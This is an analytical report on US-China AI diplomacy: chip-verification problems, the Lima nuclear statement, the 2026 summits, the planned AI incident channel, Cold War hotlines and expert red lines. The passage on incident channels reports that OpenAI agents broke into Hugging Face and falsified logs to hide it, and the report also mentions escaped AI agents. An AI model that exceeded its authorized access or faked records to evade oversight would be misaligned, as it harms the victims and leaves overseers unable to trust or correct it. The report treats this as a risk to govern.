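American export controls make an agreement harder to check because they push Chinese companies toward domestic chips. American and Taiwanese companies have sales records for the chips they sell, but outsiders can only estimate how many Huawei and others make. CNAS expects Chinese factories to produce roughly 390,000 H200-equivalents in 2026. A count that missed one in 13 of them would miss enough for the 100-day run of 10²⁶ operations, which takes about 29,000. Chinese inspectors would have a similar problem, since the United States has many more chips among which 29,000 could go uncounted.

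Controls on chipmaking machines have the opposite effect, because they keep the number of Chinese chips small. Congress is considering tightening both kinds of control. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders have cleared three bills for the annual defense package, including the Chip Security Act and restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China. She adds that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s in China. Washington may soon have good tools for locating American chips at a time when few new ones are going to China.

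Verification could also make some controls unnecessary. Shavit suggested that if the two governments agreed on acceptable uses for American chips and could verify compliance, Washington might be able to lift restrictions. That would give Chinese companies a reason to accept monitoring. But they would have to trust a technology that American politicians promote for enforcing export controls. In a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the House committee presents location checks as a way to stop the Chinese Communist Party from advancing its AI with American technology.

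Beijing has already shown how it may react to tracking functions in chips. In July 2025 China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for them. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The accusation may have been partly meant to steer buyers toward Huawei, but a function that reports a chip's location to a foreign government would worry any country's security officials.

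The same signal could support a treaty if it went to a joint body and neither government could use it on its own to switch off the chip. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties have to approve any enforcement through such devices. Chinese engineers would then need to be able to examine the design of American chips for themselves, and American engineers would need the same access to Huawei's.

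## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Washington and Beijing have agreed to hold talks, to warn each other of serious AI incidents and, according to American officials, to keep people involved in major military decisions. Only part of this is in writing, and each government has published its own account instead of a shared text. They have not yet agreed on any limit on AI development that inspectors could check.

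### The Geneva talks and the nuclear statement

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. China's Foreign Ministry led the Chinese delegation, and the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American one, according to World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing AI risks. In their separate accounts afterwards, American officials complained about Chinese misuse of AI and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions. The two governments announced no commitments, and no second round followed.

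Biden and Xi went further when they met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House statement that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese Foreign Ministry made the same commitment in a text printed in People's Daily's *外交部发言人全面介绍中美元首利马会晤情况*. Both governments added that they should develop military AI prudently. They have not gone further in writing on military AI since then.

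The nuclear commitment requires little of either country. The word "maintain" implies that people are already in control, so neither military had to change anything. The commitment also covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not the software that detects incoming missiles or recommends a response. A president with a few minutes to react to an AI system's warning would still formally be making the decision. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February that both countries showed signs of building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems despite agreeing on the principle, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

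### The Beijing and Washington summits

Official talks on AI resumed only after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On May 19 China's Foreign Ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed on a dialogue between the two governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. The announcement mentioned only promoting AI and improving its governance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been more specific. In remarks quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), he said the countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from nonstate actors, such as criminals and terrorists. That would probably require more of China than of the United States, because the best models that anyone can download are Chinese.

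Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' trade talks, discussed AI in New York on September 20. Their discussion covered a system for reporting AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制 官媒：面对AI挑战须并肩作战*. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue within the trade talks (Lianhe Zaobao, *中国商务部称中美围绕对等降税等议题达成多项共识*), which is why some headlines called it the first ever. Putting the trade negotiators in charge helps because both men can speak for their leaders, but a tariff dispute could now interrupt the AI talks.

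Xi's state visit to Washington followed on September 23–25. The White House described the results in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China published an eight-point list in Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026).

| | White House fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US artificial intelligence dialogue |
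| Status | The countries "established" it | The countries agreed to establish it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |
| Use of the term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to it | Not mentioned |

The two versions match on almost everything except the name. That difference matters only if Washington's planned new definition of "super intelligence" turns out narrower than "artificial intelligence", because the governments could then disagree about which incidents the channel covers.

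Lianhe Zaobao's *中美启动“超级智能”对话 美议员拟立法限制中国光模块* points out that neither government explained how the channel would work or what they would have to report. The Chinese list also mentioned that the two militaries would soon sign a separate memorandum on communicating in a crisis. After the summit, Trump said the United States didn't want to integrate its AI development with China's.

### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

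In a speech on November 10, ahead of the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington announced its rule on rented chips. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks from AI and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* reports that they also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. Talks on AI are supposed to continue, but Segye Ilbo's *APEC 계기 만난 트럼프·시진핑...대만·무역·AI 테이블에*, which draws on Chinese state broadcasting, notes that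 nobody has published a schedule or specific measures.

The "joint guardrails" come from Trump, who told NBC on the day of the meeting that he and Xi thought at least some minimum limits would be good. Asked what the minimum was, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026). A day later, in remarks quoted by KJZZ, he said that he and Xi were "going to do" some guardrails, so he was announcing only an intention to make rules.

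Bessent is the source for the understanding on military decisions, which VOA reports did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. In a CNBC interview quoted by The Straits Times, he described it in three different ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no major operation should be launched without human involvement. The broadest version would prevent a drone from choosing a target by itself, while the narrowest would allow a general to approve an operation and then let the drones choose every target.

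The two militaries have used similar words for different things before. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate. In 2018 China told a United Nations forum that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that a weapon someone could still switch off wouldn't count. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He also thinks nobody has worked out in enough detail how an AI error could start or widen a war.

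The presidents had an opportunity to put more in writing that same day, when they met Vladimir Putin and China published a four-point declaration by the three leaders. One point repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China*. The declaration doesn't mention AI. It promises talks on nuclear risks but sets no date for them, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Adding the Lima sentence would have brought in Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing had suggested that Washington and Beijing extend the Lima understanding to other nuclear powers, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

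It is unclear whether officials held a separate round of the AI dialogue in November, as both governments had promised. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but afterwards he, Trump and Chinese state media mostly described what the presidents had discussed. Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Trump has not committed to finishing the guardrails by then, and trade may take up much of the meeting because the current truce expires around January 10.

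### What an incident channel needs

A government can't warn its rival about an accident it doesn't know about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their big AI companies report serious incidents to domestic authorities. The United States has no general federal reporting requirement. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Since November 2025, Chinese companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but those rules are mainly about damage to a company's own networks and don't clearly cover a Chinese AI agent that breaks into an American hospital.

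Companies may also not know what their agents have done. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to July 11–13, but the company did not learn until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. The agents had falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing. If the target had been a Chinese power company, Beijing could have spent a week looking for the attacker before anyone in Washington had anything to report.

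The governments then have to agree on a threshold. Triolo suggests a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting unauthorized access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would catch problems earlier, but it could also produce so many calls about minor incidents that the governments overlook a serious one. OpenAI has already had to warn many organizations about its agents.

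An analyst quoted by Lianhe Zaobao adds that it is often hard to tell quickly whether a government, an individual or an accident caused an incident. A threshold based on damage would avoid this problem, because officials usually know that a hospital has shut down before they know why. The United States and the Soviet Union took a similar approach in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or "other unexplained" incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, so neither had to finish an investigation first.

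The channel also needs people who understand the technology and are on duty when an incident happens. Triolo thinks they could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new agencies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says news of an incident that affected nuclear command systems should reach both countries' leaders quickly, so the staff would need a direct route to them.

Protecting secrets may be the hardest requirement. Suppose an American agent breaks into a Chinese bank through a software flaw nobody else knows about. To help the bank, Washington would have to describe the flaw, which Chinese hackers could then use against American companies. If Washington describes only the damage, the bank may not be able to keep the agent out. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two governments protect such information.

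Even over a well-run channel, a government could lie by calling a deliberate attack an accident. Suppose Beijing considers an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. It expects Washington to report 95 percent of accidents, but also to claim an accident after 40 percent of deliberate attacks. If Washington calls to report an accident, Beijing's estimate of the chance that the attack was deliberate falls from 50 percent to about 30 percent. If American companies report so poorly that Washington hears of only 60 percent of accidents, the same call lowers the estimate only to 40 percent. Good reporting at home therefore makes a government's reassurances more believable abroad. The calling government can also provide evidence, for example by shutting the agents down while the other side watches the attack stop.

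### Hotlines that worked and phones that nobody answered

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some commentators have compared the planned AI channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The original link between Washington and Moscow was a teletype, a machine that prints typed messages, not a telephone. Written messages gave translators time to be accurate and leaders time to think. The two governments agreed to set up the link in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

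The hotline proved useful in the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbors. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American spy ship, President Lyndon Johnson sent planes toward it and used the hotline to tell Moscow that the planes weren't joining the war. An AI channel would likewise let one side explain an alarming event before the other misreads it. Under the hotline's 1963 design, each country supplied the keys for encoding its own messages, so neither had to reveal its more sensitive encryption methods.

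The United States and China have had a link between their leaders since 1998 and a defense telephone link since 2008, but they have communicated poorly in crises. In April 2001, before the defense link existed, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, and American officials had trouble getting their Chinese counterparts to take their calls. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said in 2021 that the hotline had sometimes rung for hours in an empty room. China canceled several regular military contacts in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023, China's defense minister refused a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* reports that experts still question how well the military channel would work in a fast-moving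 crisis.

At least one call worked as intended. In October 2020, when American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack, General Mark Milley called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that none was coming. But the call was planned, and it took place during a tense period rather than an emergency.

Beijing has often withheld military contacts in protest. Chinese officials have also long suspected that crisis hotlines, by making accidents less dangerous, make it easier for American ships and planes to operate near China's coast. That objection applies less to AI. An escaped AI agent can harm either country from a data center anywhere, so China has as much reason as America to want a warning. But the Chinese government could still stop answering during a dispute over Taiwan or chips, when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

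### Unofficial meetings that prepare the ground

Researchers and former officials can discuss proposals that their governments aren't ready to endorse. The best-known meetings among scientists are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in 2023 and have included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or deceive the people overseeing it. In Venice that September, participants called for international arrangements to prepare for AI emergencies.

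These statements show that leading American and Chinese scientists can agree on what to fear, but the scientists had no power to enforce the red lines. Two years later, the agents that broke into Hugging Face came at least close to crossing the red lines on cyberattacks and deception.

Brookings and Tsinghua University have held talks on military AI since 2019. In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, two participants published proposals. As The Straits Times reports, Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed protecting energy, finance and health care too. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries couldn't use the same words to justify different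 amounts of machine autonomy. Bessent has given several versions of the Shenzhen understanding, which shows why a shared definition would help.

Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. He worries that one country's automated defense might respond to suspicious activity, the other might mistake the response for an attack, and both systems might escalate before people can intervene. Officials could use the hotline to tell each other that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. Neither government has formally adopted these proposals. The two governments agreed on an incident channel within weeks of the publication, but the idea was already circulating, so the experts may have had little influence on the agreement.

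Other Chinese experts have modest aims. One, quoted by AI Safety in China, considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommends narrow projects, including joint exercises to rehearse for an AI emergency. An exercise would be an easy way to test whether the planned channel works. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua likewise argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

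### First steps or gestures

These agreements can be seen as first steps, since the two governments went more than two years without official AI talks and then put AI on the agenda of three summits in seven months. They also agreed on nearly the same text in September. CBS News cites analysts who thought the summit mattered because it created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. Further agreement might be possible on AI in nuclear systems. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that this may be easier to reach than agreement on other uses of AI or on nuclear weapons themselves. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

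Nothing the governments have agreed would slow AI development in either country. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy. On the day the September summit ended, senators from both parties introduced a bill to keep certain Chinese optical parts, which carry data between AI chips, out of sensitive federal systems. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that the September results might be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is close enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation harder.

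The two readings are compatible, because a hotline can make a race less dangerous without slowing it. The 1963 hotline didn't stop the missile build-up that followed, but it was still worth having in 1967. In the September agreement, the governments promised something similar, which will remain only a promise until they name who will answer, settle what they must report and send a test message.

The joint guardrails could do more, depending on what Trump and Xi put in them. If they only repeat that people should control AI, both countries can sign and carry on as before. A rule that both governments must test frontier models for dangerous abilities before release would change current practice, since China's tests are mostly for political content and America's are voluntary. It would slow developers in both countries somewhat, making it the first US-China agreement to affect the pace of the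 race.
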